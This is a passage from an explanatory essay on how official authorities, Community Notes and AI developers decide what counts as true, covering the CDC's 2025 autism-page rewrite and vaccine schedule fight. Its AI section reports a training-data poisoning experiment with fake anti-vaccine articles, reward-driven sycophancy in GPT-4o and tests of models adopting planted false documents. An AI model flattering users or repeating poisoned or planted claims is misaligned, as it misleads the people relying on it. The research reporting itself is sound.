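The evidence about the virus's origin had hardly changed in those three and a half months, but it had become respectable to say that the question was open. In March, a joint team from the WHO and China had called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, but the WHO's director-general said the idea needed more investigation. In May, 18 scientists wrote to the journal *Science* asking for both a natural origin and a laboratory accident to be taken seriously.

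The origin of the virus remains disputed. Many virologists think it passed from animals to people at a market in Wuhan, where many of the earliest known cases cluster. American intelligence agencies have disagreed with each other, and in January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided the information it needed.

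A leak would not make the virus man-made, since a researcher could have caught a natural virus while collecting or studying it. In 2023, almost all the American agencies thought that nobody had genetically engineered it. So the claim that Facebook banned may well be false, but even then the ban would have been a mistake. Facebook put this unsettled claim on the same list as the long-refuted one that vaccines cause autism, and users could not tell from the removals which had better evidence. The removals also hid how many people thought the virus was man-made.

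### The reversals of 2025

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the programme had led to "too much censorship", a charge that fact-checkers reject, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. The fact-checkers rated posts but did not remove them. Meta labelled those they rated false and showed them to fewer people.

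YouTube retired its separate COVID-19 rules in 2024. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that people banned for repeatedly breaking them could return. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* quotes the letter, in which Alphabet accuses senior Biden officials of "repeated and sustained outreach" to get it to remove videos that broke none of its rules. Raskin replied that none of the 20 Alphabet employees interviewed had described coercion. He also pointed out that YouTube began its removals, and extended them to vaccines, while Donald Trump was president.

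Both accounts come from parties with a stake in the dispute. Many of the employees Raskin quotes said only that they couldn't recall any pressure, and he chose the quotations. Alphabet's letter was unsworn, and within days of it YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit that Trump had brought over his suspended account. YouTube adopted its rules during Trump's first term, and Alphabet sent its complaint about Biden's officials during his second, so outsiders can't easily tell which decisions reflected the company's own view of the evidence.

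YouTube still defers to official bodies on medicine. Its *Medical misinformation policy* once named both local health authorities and the WHO. It now names only local health authorities, and YouTube warns that the policy may change when their guidance does. The policy bans, for example, the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That ban depends on what the health authorities say, so if they changed their minds for a bad reason, YouTube would have no grounds under its policy to object.

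### How Community Notes chooses a note

The main replacement for official positions is Community Notes. Twitter, now X, began testing it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful or not. An algorithm then decides which notes everyone sees. By December 2025, about 1.3 million people had rated notes, and the system held more than 2.2 million notes and 184 million ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026).

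At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so a group of like-minded people could push one through. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced this rule. It looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. The algorithm scores a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating as

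μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater's term, i_u, is higher for people who rate most notes helpful. The terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The algorithm infers these positions from past ratings, without being told who is on the left or the right. The note's own term, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their viewpoints and leniency would predict. X shows the note if this term is at least 0.40.

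Suppose that raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and raters on the right have a viewpoint of +1, that the overall mean is 0.3, and that all raters are equally lenient, with leniency terms of zero.

| | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful ratings from the left | 90 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| Helpful ratings from the right | 0 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 90% | 80% |
| Result under the old 84% rule | Shown | Not shown |
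| Note's own term | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Result under the 0.40 rule | Not shown | Shown |

For Note A, the predictions have to be 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0. Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.2, so the note's viewpoint, f_n, is −0.5. Ninety more users on the left who rated the note helpful would not raise i_n. Note B gets the same ratings from both sides, so its viewpoint is zero and its i_n is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

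The real algorithm also penalises large terms, which lowers both scores slightly without changing either result. In the 2022 version, the penalty on a note's own term was five times the penalty on its viewpoint term, so the algorithm attributed praise to viewpoint where possible. If five people on the left rated a note helpful and nobody else rated it, the note's own term would be only a little over 0.1.

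Twitter also tried to keep the raters' judgements independent. It scored raters by how often they had matched a note's eventual status, counting only early ratings made before that status was public, so nobody could improve their score by copying it. Raters who matched less than 66% of the time no longer affected the result. This rule excludes careless people and saboteurs, but also anyone who is often right when most others are wrong.

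X's public guide still gives 0.40 as the usual threshold for showing a note, but the company has since added separate models for different topics and groups of raters. In November 2025, after complaints that the system was slow, X began testing a new way of scoring notes, according to a comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), a body that Meta funds to review Meta's decisions. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check its decisions, which they could not do with YouTube's removals.

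### Accurate notes that arrive late

The notes that X shows are mostly accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines, the subject that researchers have checked most carefully. John Ayers and colleagues (2024) examined 205 notes about the vaccines and judged 97.5% entirely accurate.

Readers can infer much less about a note's accuracy when X doesn't show it than when X does. Suppose that 60% of proposed notes are accurate, and that X shows 13% of the accurate ones and 1% of the inaccurate ones. It would show about 8% of all notes, which is close to the real figure, and 95% of those would be accurate. But 57% of the notes it didn't show would also be accurate, only slightly less than the 60% for all proposed notes.

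Notes also influence readers. In a survey of Twitter users by Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked for the company, people who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. The researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. When Twitter showed notes to a random selection of users, those users were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, reports that notes also made the replies to a post angrier, with 16% more moral outrage.

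Most people who read a post never see its note. The same review cites a finding that only 13.5% of the notes eventually rated helpful are in place by the time a post has had half its spread. A note that cut later reposts by 30% but arrived after 80% of all reposts had happened would reduce the total by only 6%. Estimates of the average delay for notes on X range from 26 to 65.7 hours, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*.

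Most proposed notes never appear. The Decoder reports that 8.3% become visible on X and about 6% on Meta, which uses X's algorithm. About 13% of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

Critics often point out that Meta published only about 900 notes in the United States in the first six months of its notes program, while it put fact-checking labels on around 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union over a similar period. The comparison is partly unfair because Facebook's software copies a label onto every duplicate of a false post. In April 2020, about 7,500 articles by fact-checkers produced 50 million labels. At that rate, 35 million labels would take about 5,250 articles, which is still nearly six times the number of notes, and European users did see the 35 million labels.

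### Who does the checking

Volunteers seldom investigate a claim from scratch. Like Asimov's Lord Dorwin, they choose among expert sources and rely on other people's research. A note has to link to a source, and *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* (Mündges, 2026) reports that notes linking to professional fact-checks are twice as likely to win agreement. Mündges speaks for a network of European fact-checkers, and the claims fact-checkers pick may be easier to settle. But if Meta and others stop paying for fact-checks, the volunteers will have fewer to cite.

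Language models now write some of the notes. X opened the system to outside developers' AI writers in 2025, and one of them has produced more than 1,000 notes that people rated helpful, according to Punto Informatico's *Grok scrive le Community Notes, cosa significa per chi legge*. In 2026 X added "collaborative notes", in which its model, Grok, writes a draft when an experienced contributor asks for one, and other contributors rate it and suggest changes. This should reduce the delay. But if one model drafts thousands of notes, it will repeat its mistakes across them, and raters without time to check will probably miss the same mistakes.

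Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes running one of these writers during the 2026 American election campaign. The bot often couldn't read official election websites because many block automated visitors, so it had to wait for journalists or fact-checkers to publish the same facts. Its notes about what causes body odour did well, but raters reacted badly to notes explaining that COVID-19 vaccines are safe and that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, doesn't cure cancer. X restricts writers whose notes rarely succeed, so the bot took up uncontroversial health topics partly to improve its record.

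### True notes that divide the camps

The algorithm doesn't measure whether a note is true. In the example above, suppose a note correctly says that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer, and that 95% of one camp but only 25% of the other rate it helpful. The note's own term would be 0.30, and X would not show it. If 80% of each camp rated a false note helpful, its term would be 0.50, and X would show it.

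Agreement between political opponents is still good evidence that a note is accurate, because they are unlikely to share a political bias, but they can share other mistakes. In April 2020, people of all parties could have read on the WHO's website that the COVID-19 virus was not airborne, and approved a note repeating this mistake. Disagreement is much weaker evidence that a note is wrong, since one side may dislike a fact.

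Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) tested this in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, using 1.9 million notes and data on political views in 13 countries. They found that the algorithm identifies people's ideological positions but, by design, fails to moderate the most polarising posts. *Request a Note* (2025) found that notes tended to divide raters more when they cited high-quality websites or were about politics. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that X had left 93.1% of the false election claims in its sample without a note. Elections are probably the hardest subject for the system, so the figure would be lower for scams or doctored photographs.

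A determined minority can also exploit the need for agreement. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which a bad-faith group of 5% to 20% of raters was enough to suppress the helpful notes it targeted. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes what looks like a real case. A note correcting a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy reached "helpful" status within about three hours. The person who posted the story then asked more than 160,000 followers on another app to vote the note down, and it lost its status about a day later.

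Meta's Oversight Board concluded in 2026 that the slowness and scarcity of notes "raise serious doubts" about whether the system can deal with harmful misinformation, as quoted in Full Fact's *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution*. Meta nevertheless began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries that September, as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there. Mündges proposes keeping both and letting professional fact-checkers publish urgent corrections without a vote. Accurate notes on elections and vaccines would then appear within hours. But somebody would have to decide which organisations qualified, and ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found that people across the political spectrum trust notes largely because no official body writes them.

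## US health agencies since 2025: when control of the authority changes hands

For years the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main public health agency in the United States, told parents that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November 2025 it said on its website that this claim had no basis in evidence. Researchers had not discovered a link in the meantime, but Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime campaigner against vaccines, had become health secretary that February, and the CDC is part of his department.

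### New advisers and a shorter list of vaccines

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to practise "gold standard science". Scientists already accepted most of the order's principles, such as reporting uncertainty and making results reproducible. Critics objected mainly that the order put a political appointee in each agency in charge of enforcing them.

Four days later Kennedy told the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. He did not consult the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts that has advised the agency since 1964. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 members, arguing that they were too close to vaccine manufacturers, and two days later he began naming replacements.

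This committee matters more than most advisory bodies because several laws refer to its recommendations. According to *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), a court ruling on the changes, insurers and government programmes for veterans and poor families must pay for the vaccines the committee recommends. Whoever picks the members therefore influences what a vaccination costs as well as what doctors advise.

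Susan Monarez was director of the CDC for about a month. She has said Kennedy fired her in August because she refused to approve the changes he wanted to vaccine recommendations, according to HealthDay's *Trump's CDC Nominee Praises Vaccines, Without Vowing Independence From RFK Jr* (2026).

On 5 December the new committee voted 8 to 3 to stop routinely recommending hepatitis B vaccine for newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus. The same day, Trump ordered a comparison of US childhood vaccine recommendations with those of other rich countries. According to his figures, reported in the New York Sun's *Trump Orders Review of All Childhood Vaccines* (2025), the United States recommended vaccinating all children against 18 diseases when he took office, compared with 15 in Germany, 14 in Japan and 10 in Denmark. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number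 of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11 without the committee's involvement. The CDC now advised flu and rotavirus vaccines, for example, only if a doctor and the child's parents decided on them together.

A government can reasonably want a shorter schedule. Choosing how many vaccines to recommend is what Kantrowitz called a mixed decision, because it depends on costs and how much risk a country will accept, as well as on how well the vaccines work. The Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Experts and parents express concern as CDC overhauls childhood vaccine schedule* notes that Denmark has universal health care and fewer people than New York City, so its schedule may not suit the United States. But whether vaccines cause autism is a question of fact with the same answer in both countries.

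### The old wording and the new

Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026) quotes the CDC's earlier statement. The later wording comes from the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page and from news reports of its revision in July 2026.

| Date | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Before 19 November 2025 | There is "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder" |
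| From 19 November 2025 | "Vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" |
| From 19 November 2025 | "Studies supporting a link have been ignored by health authorities" |
| Added in July 2026 | "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism" |

The November version kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk. According to a footnote, the CDC had not removed it because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, a physician, had cast the deciding vote for Kennedy after Kennedy promised to leave such statements on the website.

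Cassidy bargained over the page again in July 2026, when the Senate was considering Erica Schwartz as the next CDC director. Owermohle (2026) reported in *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC's website* that the health department added the sentence about root causes, and that Cassidy called this a sign of good faith and backed Schwartz. The page's main claims stayed. When an interviewer asked Cassidy three days later whether the page was a good-faith attempt to stop spreading misinformation, he answered, "It is not" (Mother Jones, *It Looks Like Sen. Bill Cassidy Is Hurting Public Health Again*, 2026). The heading survived and the footnote changed because Cassidy had a vote to trade, so both reflected Senate bargaining more than evidence about autism.

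### Did the old page claim too much?

One of the CDC's published reasons for the rewrite has some merit. The old statement covered every vaccine, but researchers have studied some vaccines much more than others. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Federal reviews in 2014 and 2021 reached the same conclusion, and the 2021 review found no new studies. The 2014 review also discussed a survey in which parents reported autism three times as often in children who had received hepatitis B vaccine in their first month. The reviewers considered this insufficient evidence of a link.

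A more careful CDC page would have told parents that large studies had found no link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, that few studies had tested some of the other infant vaccines individually, and that there was no good reason to suspect them. The CDC went much further and cast doubt on the MMR studies too, although it admitted that official reviews rated the evidence against a link as strong. It also wrote that health agencies had said vaccines do not cause autism in order to prevent vaccine hesitancy. That would have been a bad reason to make the claim, but it wouldn't make the claim false.

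The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, cites more than 40 studies of over 5.6 million people, according to Patient Care Online (2025). AcademyHealth, a health research organisation, counts more than 50 studies and over 15 million children. These totals depend on which studies are included, and many weak studies would prove little, so the best individual studies are more informative.

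One of them, published in 2019, followed 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010, about 1% of whom received an autism diagnosis. Children who had the MMR vaccine were 7% less likely to be diagnosed than those who did not, with a margin of error from 15% less likely to 2% more likely. Even at the top of that range, the vaccine would account for about two extra cases among 10,000 children. The CDC objects that such studies overlook vulnerable groups, but Rubio (2026) explains in *Cuidado con las afirmaciones falsas de los CDC sobre vacunas y autismo* that this one also examined children with autistic siblings or other risk factors and found no increase among them.

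The CDC now suspects the aluminium in several infant vaccines, though the MMR vaccine contains none. A Danish study of 1.2 million children found no link between aluminium in vaccines and autism, according to Pharmacy Times' *CDC's Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging*. The CDC objected that one supplementary figure showed a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram of aluminium among children born from 2007 to 2018. But the study examined 50 disorders, so even if aluminium caused none of them, two or three would be expected to look statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and more once the children were split by year of birth. The result is worth checking against another country's data, but it is a poor reason to disregard the main finding.

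### Why "not ruled out" is not evidence

A study can't show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can show that any effect must be very small, as the Danish MMR study did. Alison Singer, who heads the Autism Science Foundation, slightly overstated this limit when she told CNN that no study can show that one thing does not cause another.

The CDC's new sentence would stay true however many such studies researchers carried out. Studies have not ruled out the possibility that nappies cause autism either. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 1% chance that some vaccine causes autism. A lack of usable studies is a good reason to do the research, but it should leave the parent's estimate at 1%. If researchers then run a study that would detect a real link 95% of the time, and would correctly find nothing 95% of the time if there were no link, a negative result should reduce the estimate to about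 0.05%.

The CDC also asked for much less evidence for a link between vaccines and autism. It pointed out that autism diagnoses have risen since the 1980s along with the number of infant vaccines, and conceded that correlation does not prove causation. But doctors have also widened the definition of autism since then and become better at spotting it. The WHO had made a similar mistake when it demanded more proof of airborne spread than of spread by droplets.

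### How the new wording affected readers

The psychologist Robert Böhm and three colleagues tested the two versions on 2,989 American adults and published the results in *Science* in April 2026. The Bernhard Nocht Institute for Tropical Medicine's *Communication from the US health authority CDC undermines trust in vaccinations* describes the experiment, in which one group read the old statement, a second read the new one, and a third read neither. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, the participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements about vaccines, science and government.

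People who had read the new version were less willing to get vaccinated and thought side effects were more likely. They also trusted the CDC less and were more willing to accept styles of argument common in science denial, such as demanding impossible standards of proof. The effect was similar regardless of their politics.

The participants read a short text once and reported what they intended to do, so the experiment can't show how many children will miss a vaccine. It also can't show which version is right, because an accurate warning about a dangerous vaccine would also put people off. Cornelia Betsch, one of the researchers, said the aim was to describe uncertainty in a way that fits the evidence, not to conceal it. Her team recommends that agencies openly document major changes to health messages and test in advance how the public will understand them.

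### Inheriting an institution's reputation

A track record, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence, is a good guide to future answers only if the same people, or at least the same methods, still produce them. When Kennedy took over, he acquired the CDC's name, its website and decades of goodwill from its work against measles and polio. Parents who had learned to check the site would find the new claims at the same address, and so would any search engine or AI model that treats the agency as a reliable source.

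Many of those parents had no firm opinion. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63% of adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines cause autism, and that most people were uncertain about it.

Public trust in the CDC fell after its leadership changed, though not among Republicans. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* reports that trust in the agency's recommendations held at around 75% from 2022 to 2025, then dropped to 50%. Trust fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats, while OrthoAtlanta's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* reports that it rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. Most people were probably reacting to who ran the CDC, since few can have compared the studies. Trust in state health departments also fell, from 80% to 66%, although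 Kennedy does not control them.

### The court case and the president's own list

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued over the changes. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 committee members and the votes they had taken part in, as Spencer Fane's *Judge Pauses Overhaul of Vaccine Committee and Recommendations* summarises.

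Murphy found that the medical groups would probably win on two points. First, the CDC had changed the schedule without the committee, and had given no reason except that the president had asked for a change. Second, the new committee seemed unbalanced, which would break the same law that the Climate Working Group broke. Murphy could identify only six of its 15 members with meaningful vaccine experience. The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds.

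At a hearing, Murphy asked whether a court could review the CDC's policy if the agency decided that measles was good for people and sponsored lunches where they could catch it. The government's lawyer said it could not. The lawyer was making an argument about the powers of judges, not defending measles. But if the courts accepted that argument, only Congress, the president or the voters could correct the agency.

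The government appealed in April. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) wrote, "A single district judge has frozen the architecture of the national immunization system." The government argues that the medical groups have no right to challenge the appointments, and that appointing advisers is not the kind of final decision a court can review.

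At the appeal hearing on 6 October, one judge said he couldn't tell what authority Murphy's order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. The judges did not rule that day. The committee had not met since December 2025, as tdefender noted in *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*. Murphy's order had restored the old schedule but left the country without a working panel to assess new vaccines or new evidence about existing ones.

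Trump had already tried another route. On 10 August he issued an order, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). In it he complained about the litigation and declared the shorter list himself, after "consultation with my advisors and review of available scientific evidence". He also recommended replacing the MMR vaccine with three separate shots once these are available, and giving every vaccine at a separate visit where feasible. In the next section he tells the health department to plan research on the best timing and sequence of vaccines, although the results would have been useful before he made these recommendations.

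*Executive Order Calls For Fewer Routine Childhood Vaccines, Doctors Push Back* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether the order has any legal force. *Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids* (WFAE, 2026) quotes Andrew Racine, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, who expected parents to ask whether the science had changed. "And the answer to that is no," he said.

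### How can an outsider recognise capture?

Kennedy's supporters think he rescued the committee from capture by drug companies. The newsletter tdefender, published by an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to lead, points out that Pfizer, Moderna, Merck and Sanofi help to fund the American Academy of Pediatrics. By Hardwig's standard, this funding is a fair reason to be careful with the Academy's advice. A parent who hears each side accuse the other needs to look for signs that distinguish an honest correction from a dishonest one.

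Replacing the experts is a weak sign that an authority has become less trustworthy, because a new government sometimes has good reason to replace advisers. Malone and Malone point out in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that the Biden administration dismissed two scientific panels at the Environmental Protection Agency in 2021, and that a court rejected a challenge to their replacements. Robert Malone has a stake in the argument, as one of the vaccine advisers whom Murphy suspended, but the precedent is real.

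Asking what prompted the change helps more. Corrections usually follow a new study or a newly discovered mistake, as when Cogley traced the glacier date to its source. The CDC relied mainly on official reviews published from 1991 to 2021, and had to explain away the large Danish study that came after them. Relying on old evidence isn't conclusive, because officials can also correct an old misreading of it. To its credit, the CDC gave page references for those reviews, so outsiders could see that they supported a much narrower correction than the one it made.

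Another sign is whether the people who know the subject best took part. O'Neill's memorandum mentioned talks with CDC staff and foreign officials, but the heads of three other agencies recommended changing the schedule, and none of them had a legal role in setting vaccine policy. Demetre Daskalakis, who had run the CDC division responsible for vaccination before resigning in protest, said the new autism page had no scientific basis, according to Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026). He is hardly neutral, but outsiders can infer very little from the remaining staff's silence once an agency's leaders have lost their jobs for disagreeing.

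Perhaps the best test of an official conclusion is whether the officials could have reached a different one. Kennedy had suggested for years that vaccines were linked to autism. Trump called the number of American vaccinations "ridiculous" on the day he ordered the comparison of schedules. If officials would have announced the same conclusion whatever the evidence showed, their announcement is no reason to believe it.

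The old committee passed this test at least once. In 1998 it recommended a new rotavirus vaccine for infants, and the next year it withdrew the recommendation after reports that the vaccine could cause a dangerous bowel obstruction. The withdrawal was bad for the manufacturer and embarrassing for the committee. It shows that evidence of harm could change the committee's mind, though it doesn't prove that the committee was right about everything else.

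Parents can also consult foreign sources. Danish researchers work for neither Kennedy nor his American opponents, and the WHO restated in December 2025 that vaccines do not cause autism. Health agencies in different countries can make the same mistake, as they did about airborne COVID-19. In that case they had all learned the same rule from textbooks, whereas the Danish researchers counted diagnoses in their own country.

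### Rival authorities

American doctors remain free to contradict the government, unlike Soviet geneticists after 1948, and many have. The American Academy of Pediatrics began publishing its own vaccine schedule in 2025. Kennedy called it "corporate-friendly" and warned doctors that a federal law protecting them from lawsuits doesn't cover recommendations that depart from the CDC's list. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine advice, and a group of northeastern states did the same. A wider alliance of governors later supported the medical groups in the appeal, according to Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al*.

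These bodies can advise people but can't take over the committee's legal powers. Private insurers partly made up for this in September 2025, when their main trade association promised that its members would keep covering all vaccines recommended at the time through the end of 2026. The laws that name the committee stay in force whoever its members are, even if the insurers' promise lapses.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* reports a survey about conflicting vaccine advice from the CDC and the American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation. According to TechTarget, 35% would be more likely to accept the association's advice and 16% the CDC's, while about half picked neither. The state alliances consist mostly of states with Democratic governors, so some people will choose between the CDC and its rivals based on party.

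A later administration could quickly restore the old sentence about autism to the CDC's web page. The sentence would be right about the MMR vaccine, but people who distrusted that administration would see another group of politicians rewriting the page. They would have a better reason to believe the new version if the CDC first published a review of the evidence on each vaccine and let its own scientists and outside critics comment on it in public.

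## How AI companies decide what a model treats as true

People who once looked up the CDC's page on vaccines and autism can now ask a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all run on such models. A model can't follow thousands of children for years to see who develops autism, so it relies, as most people do, on what others have written. The company that builds the model influences which sources it treats as reliable by choosing its training text, grading its practice answers, ranking the web pages it reads, and writing the instructions that accompany every conversation.

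### Four points where someone's judgement enters

A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Given the words "Vaccines do not cause", it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts billions of numbers inside it to make the word that actually followed more likely. The model therefore learns what people write, whether or not it is true. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested models on 817 questions that many people get wrong. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models generally did worst, because they were better at imitating popular mistakes.

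Developers try to make models more accurate by choosing better training text. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI used a filter to favour web pages that resembled a reference collection, which included pages that Reddit users had recommended, but nobody checked the claims individually. During training the model went through English Wikipedia about 3.4 times, but less than half of the filtered web text. A filter like this helps with vaccines and autism, because encyclopedias and medical journals mostly get the subject right. It would not have corrected the 5-micron rule for airborne particles, because the best textbooks got it wrong too.

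A small amount of false text can also do damage. Daniel Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with made-up anti-vaccine articles, which cost about $5 to generate. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful medical content, yet models corrupted this way did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. The models were small and the effect was modest, but the experiment suggests that a company could miss the problem if it looked only at test scores.

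After this first stage, a model can continue an anti-vaccine blog post as fluently as a medical textbook. To make it answer questions well, developers have it write several answers to the same question and reward it for the better ones, as graded by people or another model. A person comparing "No, large studies have found no link" with "Scientists disagree about this" has to know which is right, but usually knows little about medicine. If the company tells its graders to check medical claims against official websites, they will judge answers by the CDC's wording. If another model does the grading, it may have learned from much the same text as the model it grades, and will tend to miss the same mistakes.

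Some companies also use ratings from ordinary users. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation of why an April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too quick to flatter people and agree with them. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Such votes can punish a true answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether vaccines cause autism, and 200 of them believe they do. If half of the believers vote against a correct answer and 5% of the others vote for it, it gets 100 votes against and 40 in favour.

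Training text is already months old when a company releases a model, so many models also search the web. A search system picks a handful of pages out of billions for the model to base its answer on. The system might favour popular pages, recent ones or government websites, and each choice could produce a different answer about autism. Some developers narrow the search much further. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI introduced healthcare versions of its models in November 2026 that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. Whoever chooses the journals and agencies in such an index decides many of the model's answers in advance.

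Finally, a company can put standing instructions, often called a system prompt, in front of every conversation, where users don't normally see them. These instructions are the easiest way to correct a mistake or introduce one. An instruction such as "For medical questions, rely on national health authorities" takes a minute to write and can affect every user the same day, whereas retraining a model is slow and expensive.

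### When the official page changes

In November 2025, the CDC withdrew its flat denial that vaccines cause autism. Existing models' training didn't change, so a model answering without a web search would have continued to deny the link. If the same model searched the web and had instructions to prefer official sources, it would have found the new wording and might have repeated it. The training text for later models included the new page, but also many articles criticising it.

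*ClashEval* (2024), by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, tested what models do when a document contradicts something they have learned. It asked six leading models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and gave them documents with altered answers. Models that could answer correctly without the document gave its false answer more than 60% of the time. This happened less often when the false answer was far from the truth or the model's initial confidence was high.

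Those models are now old, and the results may not hold for current ones. If they do, a changed page about autism should be fairly unlikely to mislead a model, since its training data includes a great deal on the subject. An official page about a new disease could mislead it more easily, because the training data would include little about the disease and the page may be almost the only source. One example is the WHO's announcement in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne.

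*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that adds a note supporting a wrong answer to each question and varies how authoritative the note's source sounds. In the weakest version, "one source suggests" the answer. In a stronger version, the answer "is strongly suggested", and the strongest attributes it to "the verified source". Only the first two versions also mention the right answer, so a cleaner comparison keeps the wording nearly constant and attributes the wrong answer either to a verified expert source or to a user who claims expertise. The paper's full title describes deferring to a source and agreeing with a user as "not interchangeable". A company that has trained its model not to flatter people therefore can't assume that the model has also learned to doubt an official-looking page.

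These experiments use planted errors. A more direct test would be to give a model the CDC's old page and then its new one, ask the same question each time, and publish both answers. A good answer based on the new page would tell a parent that the CDC had changed its position, that no new study had prompted the change, and that large studies have found no link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A preference for official sources would not by itself lead a model to mention any of this.

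### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a new constitution that it uses to train Claude. The section on honesty asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when a government agency or an official scientific body takes a different position. Claude should also disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and not to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. Under these rules, the CDC's rewrite should have changed Claude's answer only as far as the CDC's reasons justified. They would have justified a slight change, because few studies have tested some of the infant vaccines individually.

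Anthropic also worries that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It therefore wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and help people reason for themselves, though Claude may still tell them that a claim is false.

Letting a model disagree with official bodies helps only if the model is right more often than they are when the two disagree. Suppose Claude and the official bodies give different answers to 200 out of 10,000 yes/no questions. If Claude is right about 60% of those, following its own judgement produces 40 more correct answers than following the official bodies. If it is right about 40%, it produces 40 fewer. Researchers could estimate the real figure by training a model only on text from before a known official mistake came to light, then checking whether it spots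 the mistake. They would also need to include cases where the official body was right and its critics were wrong, because otherwise a model could score well just by disagreeing.

Outsiders also can't see all of Anthropic's rules. The company may give Claude more specific guidelines, such as advice on how to weigh search results of differing reliability. These guidelines must not conflict with the constitution, but Anthropic may use some mainly in training and not publish them widely. Even a guideline that looks like a technical detail, such as a list of trusted websites, might determine what Claude tells a parent about vaccines.

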